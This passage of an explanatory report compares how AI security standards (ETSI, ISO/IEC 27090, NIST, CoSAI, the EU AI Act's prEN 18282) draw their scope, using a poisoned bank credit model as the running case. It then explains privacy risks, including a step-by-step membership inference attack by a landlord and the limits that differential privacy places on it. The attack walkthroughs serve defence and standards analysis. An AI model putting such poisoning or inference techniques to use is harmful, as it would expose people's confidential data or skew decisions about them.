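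ETSI also recommends that developers and operators support "End-users and Affected Entities" during and after a cybersecurity incident, to contain and reduce its effects. This comes close to covering the 200 people in group B whom the poisoned model turned down, since finding them and reconsidering their loan applications would be a natural way to provide that support.

ETSI defines affected entities as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. An applicant denied a loan because of a model's decision is directly affected, so on a literal reading she isn't an affected entity, and she isn't an end-user either if she dealt only with the loan officer. This is probably a drafting mistake, because ETSI adds that affected entities don't necessarily interact with the system, which suggests that the drafters meant people who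 suffer the effects of a system without using it.

Even on a generous reading, the standard would give the bank only a recommendation, and only after a cybersecurity incident. If the model had instead learned its bias from the loan officers' past decisions, the same 200 people would have no claim to support under the standard.

### The UK Code behind the European standard

According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK, ETSI's standard EN 304 223 builds on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI cybersecurity, which went through a global consultation in 2024. It also builds on guidelines for secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

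According to ETSI's definition of end-users, the category exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on developers, operators and those who control data. The ETSI standard is not called a code, so this sentence appears to be left over from the British document.

techUK expects the British government to update the Code in turn to match ETSI's European standard, EN 304 223, and reports that the government's science and technology department wants more companies to adopt the standard. If the update follows the standard closely, the Code will, like the standard, be a cybersecurity document that also requires notices about data and recommends explainable outputs.

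### A narrower noun: ISO/IEC 27090

SC 27 changed the scope of its guidance on threats to AI between draft and publication. In May 2025, ISO27001security recorded the committee's description as covering "security threats and failures in artificial intelligence (AI) systems". *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025*, the draft's entry in the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) webstore, gives the same wording. By September, SC 27 had revised the scope to "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems".

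The new word, "compromises", then appeared in the title. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), a catalogue entry for the June 2026 final draft, has "threats and compromises" in the English title, but the German title still uses "Fehlern" (failures or errors). The edition published in October kept "compromises".

The change probably excludes drift. A model fails when it stops doing its job properly, whatever the reason, so the credit model that kept treating freelance work as a sign of risk was a failure in an AI system. It is much harder to call that a compromise, because nobody had interfered with the model and it worked exactly as it had when the bank installed it. Drift would count as a compromise only on the loose reading of integrity. Skewed historical data would be excluded for the same reason.

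The word "compromise" doesn't exclude every accident by itself. A power cut makes a model unavailable, which could count as compromising the system. The revised scope excludes power cuts because it covers only what is "specific to" AI systems, and a power cut would stop ordinary software too. Adding "specific to" also excludes many other conventional problems that the earlier wording covered.

It is unclear how much the old wording covered, because "security" may apply to "failures" as well as to "threats". A security failure might be a broken access control, in which case drift was never in scope. The consultant who runs ISO27001security complained about this vagueness when the standard was a draft, asking whether security failures were vulnerabilities, control failures, events, incidents or perhaps compromises.

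In 2025, when the earlier scope was still recent, he described the drafts as focused on deliberate, malicious attacks by capable adversaries, and said they disregarded insiders and accidents such as design flaws and bugs. ISO27001security makes nearly the same criticism of the published edition. If he is right about both, SC 27 had little text about ordinary failures to remove, and the word it dropped had seemed to cover more than the guidance did.

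This is one consultant's view, but the published standard's structure is consistent with it. One main clause covers types of compromise, and another covers mitigations and how they interact. The annexes map attacks to parts of a system and stages of its life cycle, describe AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

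A scope clause can be a poor guide to how much attention a document gives a topic. The phrase "threats and compromises specific to AI systems" does not exclude the engineer who changed 2,000 entries in the bank's training file, since she compromised the model just as the outsider did. A bank that read only the scope clause would expect plenty of advice about employees like her, but according to ISO27001security it would find rather little.

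SC 27 also excludes misuse, without a list like CoSAI's. Its standard covers threats *to* AI systems, which ISO27001security takes to mean threats that worry the system's owner. On that reading, the standard doesn't cover a spammer who uses a chatbot to improve his messages, because he may harm many people but doesn't harm the chatbot. ISO27001security also says the standard excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems. If that is correct, the exclusion is strange, because poisoned training data does the same damage whether a person or a machine prepared it.

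### An umbrella and a separate security document: NIST

NIST has less need for an exclusion list because its AI Risk Management Framework already covers fairness, explainability and the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, covers cybersecurity separately by applying the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework groups security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

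NIST released the Profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and asked for comments by 30 January 2026. It planned to use them for a fuller public draft later in 2026, so the details may change.

NIST's preliminary draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI to defend against cyberattacks, and building resilience against attacks that use AI, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. Only the first area is AI security in the sense of protecting AI. A bank with no AI of its own could still use the advice on resilience, because criminals may send its staff convincing fake messages that a chatbot wrote.

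NIST also uses a broad idea of an AI system. Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, points out that the draft doesn't define AI. It counts any system that uses AI capabilities as an AI system, including applications, infrastructure and organisations. The Profile's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the word "cybersecurity", as it does in ETSI's standard, though NIST has an established framework to show what it means by the word.

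Farmer, a lawyer, describes the Profile as building on the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework without replacing existing security frameworks. A bank that used all three could handle the poisoned training file under the Profile and the loan officers' biased decisions under the AI Risk Management Framework. This arrangement is tidier than CoSAI's, because CoSAI excludes a topic without saying who should address it.

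The arrangement only works if organisations use the whole set of documents, all of which are voluntary. A bank can adopt the Profile and describe its AI as managed according to NIST's guidelines without using the framework that deals with fairness, even though the arrangement makes that framework easier to find.

### Two parts of one incident guide

NIST may soon draw a similar line within a single document. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announces a report on a workshop held in May. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

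NIST now plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. In *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the government technology news outlet MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

This could suit a bank that has found a gap between two groups and doesn't yet know why. Without first deciding which standard applied, its staff could start with the advice on malfunctions, then turn to the advice on cybersecurity if access records showed that someone had changed the training file. However, Part B is only a possibility, and NIST could still publish Part A alone.

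### One phishing email under all four

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write a message that appears to come from a bank's head office, then sends it to a clerk. CoSAI excludes the question of whether the chatbot should have refused, though its workstream for defenders might help the bank catch the message. ETSI requires organisations to keep their staff aware of AI-related security threats, which could help the clerk, but has no provision on what a chatbot should refuse to write. SC 27 addresses threats to AI systems, and in this case nobody has attacked the chatbot. NIST's Profile would help the bank withstand such attacks.

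So the bank can get some help from three of the four bodies. But none of these security documents clearly makes the chatbot's developer responsible for preventing the message, even though it is part of a cyberattack. The table compares the four scopes more generally.

| Document | Date | Method | What is in | What is out | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's charter | 2024 | Exclusion list | Security risks specific to AI systems, such as model theft and prompt injection | Misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias, malware and phishing generation | "Scaled abuse prevention" |
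| ETSI's EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Positive definition | AI security as a subset of cybersecurity | No topic by name; academic research systems that nobody will deploy | Human oversight, explainable outputs, information about data use, drift, system failure |
| ISO/IEC 27090, as described by ISO27001security | October 2026 | Narrower noun | Threats and compromises specific to AI systems | Failures that involve no compromise; misuse of AI against others | Very little |
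| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | December 2025, preliminary draft | Umbrella framework with a separate security document | Security of AI systems, AI in cyber defence, resilience against attacks that use AI | Fairness and other characteristics that the AI Risk Management Framework covers | Attacks that use AI against systems without any |

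## The EU AI Act: one law, separate standards

NIST's frameworks and CoSAI's guidance are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is a law, and it requires a single system to have many properties. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company executives, lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, so the bank's model would be high-risk.

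Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is a provider, so it has to manage the model's risks, govern its training data, keep logs, write instructions, arrange human oversight and secure the model against attack. The bank is also a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

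The Act describes these duties in general terms. Harmonised standards "translate legal requirements into technical specifications", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. JTC 21 has divided this work among about ten documents.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Article 15 contains three requirements, which apply for the whole life of a high-risk system:

- Accuracy: the system is accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider states how accurate it is in the instructions for use.
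- Robustness: the system copes as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the suggested methods.
- Cybersecurity: the system resists attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

The robustness paragraph also covers bias. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. If the bank retrained its model every month on the model's own decisions, this month's refusals in group B could lead next month's model to refuse even more people in that group.

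Article 15(5) then lists the dangers that AI-specific security measures should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Model poisoning means tampering with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the bank downloads and adapts. Confidentiality attacks include membership inference, model inversion and model extraction. CEN-CENELEC repeats the list almost word for word in the scope clause of prEN 18282, the draft standard that supports Article 15(5). Prompt injection isn't on the list, but JTC 21 has added a subclause on threats to generative models.

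prEN 18282 refers to both "unauthorized" and "malicious" third parties. "Unauthorized" comes from Article 15(5), which is binding, while "malicious" comes only from a recital, so a provider would be safer to plan for any unauthorised third party, malicious or not.

### Robustness against errors and resilience against attacks

Robustness and cybersecurity both require a model to keep working when something goes wrong. Cybersecurity differs in that it deals with attackers who look for the model's weak points, rather than with accidental errors.

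Suppose one in every 1,000 small random changes to an application reverses the bank's decision. If 10,000 applications each contain a typing mistake, the bank can expect about ten wrong decisions. But if a fraudster submits 5,000 random variants of a single application, and the variants succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. The fraudster can then reuse that variant. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measured only the average error rate would miss most of the danger.

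The remedies differ too. A second copy of the model on another server protects the bank if the first server fails, but the fraudster's application would fool both copies. Limiting queries would slow the fraudster down but wouldn't correct typing errors.

### Two boundaries in prEN 18282

According to the introduction to the draft standard prEN 18282, conventional cybersecurity requirements "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". The draft would therefore cover the outsider's poisoning of the training file but not the stolen password.

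The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) is broader because it refers to the system's vulnerabilities in general. An attacker can use a stolen password to alter a model's performance, just as they can use a weakness in its training. Even if the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, following it would probably give the bank a presumption of conformity with only part of Article 15(5).

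CEN-CENELEC states that the draft prEN 18282 "does not replace" requirements on data governance, human oversight, fundamental rights and similar matters. Unlike CoSAI in its exclusion list, JTC 21 reminds providers that they have other duties and expects them to use the draft with the other harmonised standards. ETSI's EN 304 223 does include a few provisions on oversight and explainable outputs.

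Neither boundary appears in the May 2026 scope clause, where most readers would look for it. The clause refers to "the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems" and mentions AI-specific vulnerabilities only when it introduces the technical solutions. CEN-CENELEC's project description, which probably dates from the start of work in 2024, has a scope clause stating that the document addresses cybersecurity specifically for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". Catalogues use the scope clause as a product description, so a buyer could easily expect advice on conventional cybersecurity, such as passwords. Restoring the sentence that excludes it would help prevent this misunderstanding.

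### From circumstances to measures

The main clauses of prEN 18282 form a chain. The bank might follow it like this:

1. Circumstances: the bank describes where and how the model operates and identifies the assets that matter for its security, including the training file.
2. Vulnerabilities: it looks for weaknesses specific to AI. One is that the model learns from whatever decisions are in the file, right or wrong.
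3. Threats: it considers who might exploit each weakness, such as an outsider who wants to change approvals to refusals.
4. Risks: it combines the probability of an incident with the size of the resulting loss or disruption, and decides which risks are relevant.
5. Measures: it chooses ways to deal with the relevant risks.
6. Testing: it checks whether the measures work, for example by testing how well the model resists poisoned data.

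The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each end with a subclause that links them to each other and to the measures. An auditor should therefore be able to trace a measure to the vulnerability it addresses, and check whether the bank has done anything about a given vulnerability.

For each danger in Article 15(5), the draft has separate subclauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. To prevent poisoning, the bank could require two people to approve any change to the training file. It could detect poisoning by comparing the file with an archived copy, respond by suspending the model, and resolve the problem by restoring the file and retraining. CEN-CENELEC defines control as limiting the consequences of threats or attacks over time. Having staff review a sample of refusals every week might qualify.

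The provider has to document every stage of this chain, and documentation requirements also apply to the instructions for use. The records are especially important because a provider can use an alternative measure when a recommended technique isn't reasonably attainable. It has to justify that choice in the technical documentation.

### Whether a model flaw needs an attacker

"Model flaws" is an odd item in the list of dangers because a flaw can exist without an attacker, while the other items are things an attacker does or uses. The model that learned from the loan officers' unfair refusals was flawed from its first day, and the other model misjudged freelancers after the world had changed.

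The text of Article 15(5) gives an argument for including such cases. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and resolve model flaws, without requiring that anyone exploit them. The draft follows the same pattern, with five subclauses on model flaws like those on poisoning.

But the context suggests that not every flaw is a cybersecurity matter. The list explains how to address vulnerabilities, and the paragraph is about third parties who exploit them. Article 15 also covers errors and faults in a separate paragraph on robustness, which would be largely redundant if every flaw were a cybersecurity matter. In its introduction, CEN-CENELEC describes the threat as "exploitation of model flaws", and a later clause covers testing for the exploitation of a model or algorithm.

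The best reading of prEN 18282 is that it covers any flaw someone could plausibly exploit, even if nobody has done so yet. Security teams treat ordinary software this way, fixing vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. On this reading, the credit model's leniency towards group A would be a vulnerability under the draft, since fraudsters could exploit it. Another standard would still have to cover the refusal of the 200 sound borrowers in group B.

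This reading leaves some cases unclear, because an inventive attacker can find a use for almost any flaw. The draft's step for deciding which risks are relevant should filter out far-fetched ones. A definition of "model flaw" that mentioned exploitation would be more reliable.

### The other standards in the set

*AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality and standards website, lists JTC 21's main documents. The table matches those most relevant to high-risk systems with the articles of the Act they mainly concern.

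| Subject | Article | Standard | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development |
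| Robustness | 15 | None on the list | |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

Standards cover Article 15 the least evenly. Cybersecurity has a detailed draft, but the only European standard on accuracy in the list is for systems that interpret images, so it doesn't apply to a credit model. The international committee SC 42 has published a series on the robustness of neural networks and is working on performance measurement for classification, but international standards don't give a presumption of conformity by themselves. Portail Qualité names only 17 of the 35 JTC 21 documents in development, so the others may include a general standard on accuracy and robustness.

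JTC 21 is preparing a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, on how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act, according to *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a page from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts. The report can show the bank that two standards overlap, but it will contain no requirements or guidance, and following it will not give a presumption of conformity.

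### How risk management joins the standards

The draft standard prEN 18228 should bring the different properties together. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of this standard, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider has to set objective criteria for that decision, but the draft doesn't specify any acceptable levels. The bank would therefore have to decide how large a gap between groups A and B it could justify.

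JTC 21 designed prEN 18282 to feed into this process, and it doesn't set up a separate risk management system. According to its introduction, its methods identify AI-specific cybersecurity risks that providers "can" consider within the overall risk management system. One subclause covers how accepting a cybersecurity risk relates to the controls for the whole system.

The formal connection is weaker than this suggests. A standard can make another document's contents compulsory through a normative reference. The draft of prEN 18282 has no normative references, and prEN 18228 has only one, to a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that JTC 21 has apparently since split into three parts. A provider could probably conform to either draft without reading the other, although it would still need to satisfy both articles of the Act.

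The two drafts also tend to cover harm to different parties. A note to CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization", but the risk management draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers harm to people, as well as damage to property or infrastructure when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

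Suppose the bank earns €400 from each loan to a sound borrower. If the outsider's poisoning leads to 200 wrongful refusals, the bank loses €80,000, or less if it lends the money to somebody else. A security team might reasonably rate this a minor risk for a large bank. But the refusals could give a whole group of applicants unequal access to credit, which is a serious matter for fundamental rights. If the security team passed on only its own rating, the risk management team could badly underestimate the problem.

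prEN 18282 doesn't ignore these people. Its introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights, and it also includes the Act's general definition of risk, which doesn't restrict harm to organisations. But a direct instruction to assess the effects of each attack on the people concerned would make the connection much safer.

### One poisoned file and several records

The outsider's changes to the training file would fall under several standards. The table lists the records the bank would probably need, based on the articles of the Act and the subjects of the standards.

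| Subject | Standard | What the bank would record | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Where the 2,000 decisions came from and how staff checked them | Provider |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | The weakness in the training process, the threat of poisoning, the chosen measures and the test results | Provider |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | The gap between 60% and 40% and what the bank did about it | Provider |
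| Risk management | prEN 18228 | The possible harm to applicants, the controls and the reason for accepting any remaining risk | Provider |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | How the system records its operation, and the logs themselves | Provider for the design, deployer for keeping the logs |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | How loan officers can question a refusal, and who has this job | Provider for the design, deployer for the staff |

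These records overlap. Comparing the file with an archived copy checks data quality and can also detect poisoning. Doing it twice would be wasteful, but the greater danger is that each team would assume the other had done it. The risk management file, which CEN-CENELEC defines as the records and other documents that risk management produces, is the obvious place to note which team is responsible. It also contains the provider's test plans, so the bank could keep its plans for poisoning tests there.

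If the bank had bought the model from a software vendor, the vendor would be the provider and would have to keep most of these records. The bank would remain the deployer, and Article 27 of the Act requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using them. JTC 21 is working on a technical report about such assessments. The vendor might not know which groups borrow from the bank, and the bank might not know how someone could poison the training file. The vendor would pass on what it knows mainly through the instructions for use.

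The standards also define incidents in two ways. prEN 18282 defines an incident in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. prEN 18228 repeats the Act's term "serious incident", which includes an incident that leads to a breach of legal obligations protecting fundamental rights. Providers have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

If staff had discovered the altered entries before training, the bank would have had a cybersecurity incident but not a serious incident, since no applicant would have suffered. If the model had instead learned its bias from the loan officers, the bank could have a serious incident without a cybersecurity incident, provided group B shares a characteristic that equality law protects. Once the poisoned model started refusing people, both definitions could apply. The bank would then need its security staff and discrimination lawyers to exchange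 information quickly.

None of the titles on JTC 21's list refers to compensating people or reconsidering past decisions. The risk management draft has a subclause on actions to take after a system is in use. These could include finding the 200 applicants, but the more obvious reading is that the bank should correct the model for future applicants. The bank therefore shouldn't rely on the standards alone to work out what it owes the people it has already refused.

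### The enquiry, the Official Journal and the deadlines

Enquiry is the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft European standard. CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on prEN 18282 on 7 May 2026, and the risk management draft went to enquiry the same month. DIN, the German member of CEN-CENELEC, accepted public comments on prEN 18282 until 15 July. No result appears to be public yet.

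Comments may not change the first edition much. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which an AI standard with a positive enquiry can skip the usual formal vote. JTC 21 would then address the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. If this procedure applies to prEN 18282, as seems likely, the confusion between "malicious" and "unauthorized" could remain in the published standard even if every commenter noticed it. The Commission could still decline to cite the standard.

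So far the Commission has cited only one of these standards, EN 18286. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. EN 18286 concerns a provider's quality management system, so following it gives the bank no presumption that its model can resist poisoning. The other standards were still in development in late October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

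The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The requirements have hardly changed, according to the National Law Review.

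Transparency is a concern as well as speed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, which would leave the bank less than eleven months to apply the standard before its duties begin. That date may slip, since the same entry gives August 2025 as the due date for an enquiry that opened in May 2026. The bank's duties under Article 15 don't depend on the standard, so if the Commission hasn't cited it by December 2027, the bank will have to show by other means that its model is secure.

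## Privacy: protecting data from intruders and limiting its authorised use

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers confidentiality attacks, so a bank that secures its credit model under the Act also protects some of its customers' privacy. But that provision concerns unauthorised third parties, and many privacy problems involve people who are authorised to access the data. For example, a password keeps outsiders away from the training data but does not limit how the bank's staff use it.

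Privacy means preventing unauthorised access to personal data and limiting what people with authorised access may do with it. Security measures mostly deal with access, so a bank could have excellent security and still use its customers' data in ways they would object to.

### NIST's overlapping circles

The draft of NIST's Privacy Framework 1.1 (NIST, 2025), a voluntary guide to managing privacy risk, shows cybersecurity risks and privacy risks as two overlapping circles. It also adds a section on AI. The latest final version is 1.0 (NIST, 2020). NIST (2026) promised the final version 1.1 during 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

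NIST describes privacy events as "potential problems individuals could experience" when an organisation handles data, at any stage from collection to disposal. These problems range from embarrassment to discrimination, financial loss and physical harm. Privacy overlaps with security when the problems start with a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as theft by outsiders or unauthorised access or use by employees.

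NIST uses smart electricity meters to illustrate privacy problems outside the overlap with security. Detailed records of a household's electricity use can reveal what people do at home, so residents may feel watched even though the meters are "operating as intended" and nobody has stolen any data.

NIST doesn't place AI cases on the diagram, but its descriptions make most of them easy to place:

| Case | Circle | Reason |
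|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies a model that forecasts interest rates from public data | Cybersecurity only | The bank loses a trade secret, but the model contains nothing about any individual |
| A thief copies the customer records in a training file | Both | Confidential data about people leaks |
| An outsider uses membership inference to learn whether a customer's record was in the file | Both | The outsider learns something confidential about a person |
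| The bank trains its credit model on messages that customers wrote to its helpdesk | Privacy only | The staff had access and the bank approved the project |
| The bank's model correctly infers from card payments that a customer is seriously ill | Privacy only | The system works as the bank intended |

The helpdesk case would move into the overlap between the cybersecurity and privacy circles if a data scientist had used the messages without asking anyone, because that would be unauthorised use by an employee. The training run and the model could be identical, and the customers would be no better or worse off. For cybersecurity, "authorised" means authorised by the bank. A customer's permission matters only for privacy, where NIST lists training on data collected without individuals' consent among the risks of AI.

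NIST distinguishes privacy risk from compliance risk because an organisation can obey every applicable law and still cause problems for people.

The health inference is the clearest example of a privacy problem that security can't detect. The payment records stay where the bank wants them, nobody has altered them, and the system is available. The inference is correct, so it doesn't violate integrity even on the loose reading, which requires information to be correct. Making the model more accurate would only expose more customers' illnesses to the bank's staff. Access controls on a medical file couldn't have prevented this, because the customer never gave the bank one. The bank created the sensitive information itself, and NIST includes generating data among the operations that can cause privacy problems.

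### Membership inference step by step

Membership inference is a less obvious member of the overlap than theft, because the attacker may use the model just as any customer would. Suppose the bank's website has a tool that estimates a household's monthly spending. The bank trained it only on customers who had fallen behind on their loans, and says so in the tool's documentation. A landlord wants to know whether a prospective tenant is one of them:

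1. He takes the tenant's details from her rental application and the bank statements attached to it. They show that she spends €2,000 a month.
2. He enters everything except her spending into the tool, which estimates €2,020.
3. He calculates the error, which is €20.
4. He compares the error with a threshold. To choose one, he could train a similar model on records he already holds and see how much smaller its errors are on the records it learned from. Suppose this gives him a threshold of €30.
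5. The tenant's error is below €30, so he guesses that her record was in the training file, which would mean that she had fallen behind on a loan.

He could be wrong, because the tenant may have ordinary habits that any decent model would predict well. Two rates therefore matter in judging the attack. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the file whom it correctly identifies as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of people outside the file whom it wrongly identifies as members.

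Suppose the landlord's attack has a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a large letting agency uses it on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the file. The agency would correctly identify 300 people and wrongly identify 990, who might lose a flat as well. Fewer than one in four of its identifications would be right, so an attacker who wants reliable answers about particular people needs a low false-positive rate.

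Researchers often measure the attack with a game, which *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits to Yeom and colleagues. Someone trains a model, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new one from the same population. The attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's "advantage" is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for random guessing and 29 percentage points for the landlord.

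### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation. When training a model, developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. The noise tends to make the model less accurate, and accuracy can drop more for some groups than for others.

To define it, imagine two training files that are identical except for one person's record. Training is partly random, so each file could produce many different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of files and every set of possible models,

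probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record + δ

The numbers ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) set the strength of the guarantee. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. A larger ε allows the two probabilities to differ by a larger factor, and δ is an extra allowance, ideally close to zero.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Take the set of all models that would make the landlord guess that the tenant was in the file. If she was in the file, the probability of getting one of these models is his true-positive rate. If she wasn't, it is his false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

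true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this form, taken from earlier work by Hall and colleagues. It holds however clever the attacker is, because the set can contain any models the attacker chooses.

With δ near 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, ε = 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 2.7%, because e is about 2.718. The letting agency could expect to identify at most 27 of the 1,000 people in the file, instead of 300, and would wrongly identify 990 others. With ε = 8, e^8 is about 2,981, so the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. The fuller bound in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) never exceeds 100%, but with ε = 8 it still allows a true-positive rate of 99.97%.

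The guarantee also limits how confident an attacker can become. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that if the chance that a person was in the file was 50% beforehand, an attacker who has seen the model can be right about whether they were in it with a probability of at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends this to any starting probability. In effect, seeing the model can multiply the odds that the person was in the file by at most e^ε. The table applies these limits to several values of ε, with δ = 0.

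| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest probability of membership, if 50% beforehand | Highest probability of membership, if 1% beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The last column is the most relevant to the letting agency, because 1% of the people it checks were in the file. With ε = 1, even its best guess that someone was in the file would have less than a 3% chance of being right. With ε = 8, the guarantee doesn't rule out the agency being almost certain that someone was in the file.

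Reporting only the attacker's advantage can hide this. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or about 46 percentage points when ε = 1 and δ = 0. But an attacker could reach 46 points only with a false-positive rate of about 27%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same guarantee limits the advantage to 1.7 points. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* warns against relying on advantage alone for a similar reason.

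### Rare failures and realistic attackers

A δ above zero weakens the guarantee, even when it barely raises the cap on the true-positive rate. Suppose a training procedure published each record in full with a probability of one in 100,000. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, and the cap would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. But if the file held 100,000 records, the procedure would expose one customer on average, and anyone who saw that customer's record would know for certain that it was in the file.

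*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) finds no general cap on an attacker's confidence when δ is above zero. A cap is possible only if rare results are excluded, so users of (ε, δ)-privacy have to accept some probability of failure. For example, a bank with 100,000 records should choose a δ far below one in 100,000.

However, an attack can fail even when ε is large, because the guarantee has to hold against someone who knows every record except one, and few landlords know that much. Suppose the bank published only whether the number of defaulters in a file was odd or even. No finite ε applies, because someone who knew about everyone else in the file could work out whether the last person had defaulted. But a landlord who didn't know about the others would learn almost nothing.

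*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* analyses a more realistic attacker, who knows a pool of people but not which half of them were in the training data. It describes a procedure that doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε but would limit this attacker to being right two-thirds of the time. So a bank that trains with ε = 8 may be reasonably safe from the attacks it is likely to face, but it would need to show this by testing, because ε alone doesn't guarantee it. Even then, future attacks may be stronger than the ones tested. NIST's 2025 guidelines on evaluating differential privacy guarantees should help buyers interpret the ε that a vendor advertises.

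### Whether the bank should have used the data

Suppose the bank trains its credit model on 100,000 customers' helpdesk messages with ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ. An outsider could learn almost nothing from the model about whether any particular customer's messages were used to train it. But the customers wrote to the helpdesk about lost cards and forgotten passwords, and they may not want the bank to judge their creditworthiness by how they write.

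Differential privacy does not address that objection. It compares the bank's model with one trained without one customer's messages, and both models use the messages of the other 99,999 customers. The definition does not depend on how the bank collected the data or what it told people, so ε would be the same whether every customer had agreed to the project or none had.

Differential privacy does not prevent the health inference either. Suppose the bank's model learns from 100,000 customers that a certain pattern of card payments usually means a serious illness, and the bank applies this to one customer, Maria, for whom it is true. Her own record hardly affected what the model learned, so the bank would have reached the same conclusion about her if she had never been in the training file. Differential privacy permits this by design, because it is meant to let people learn about a population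 without learning whether any one person's data contributed.

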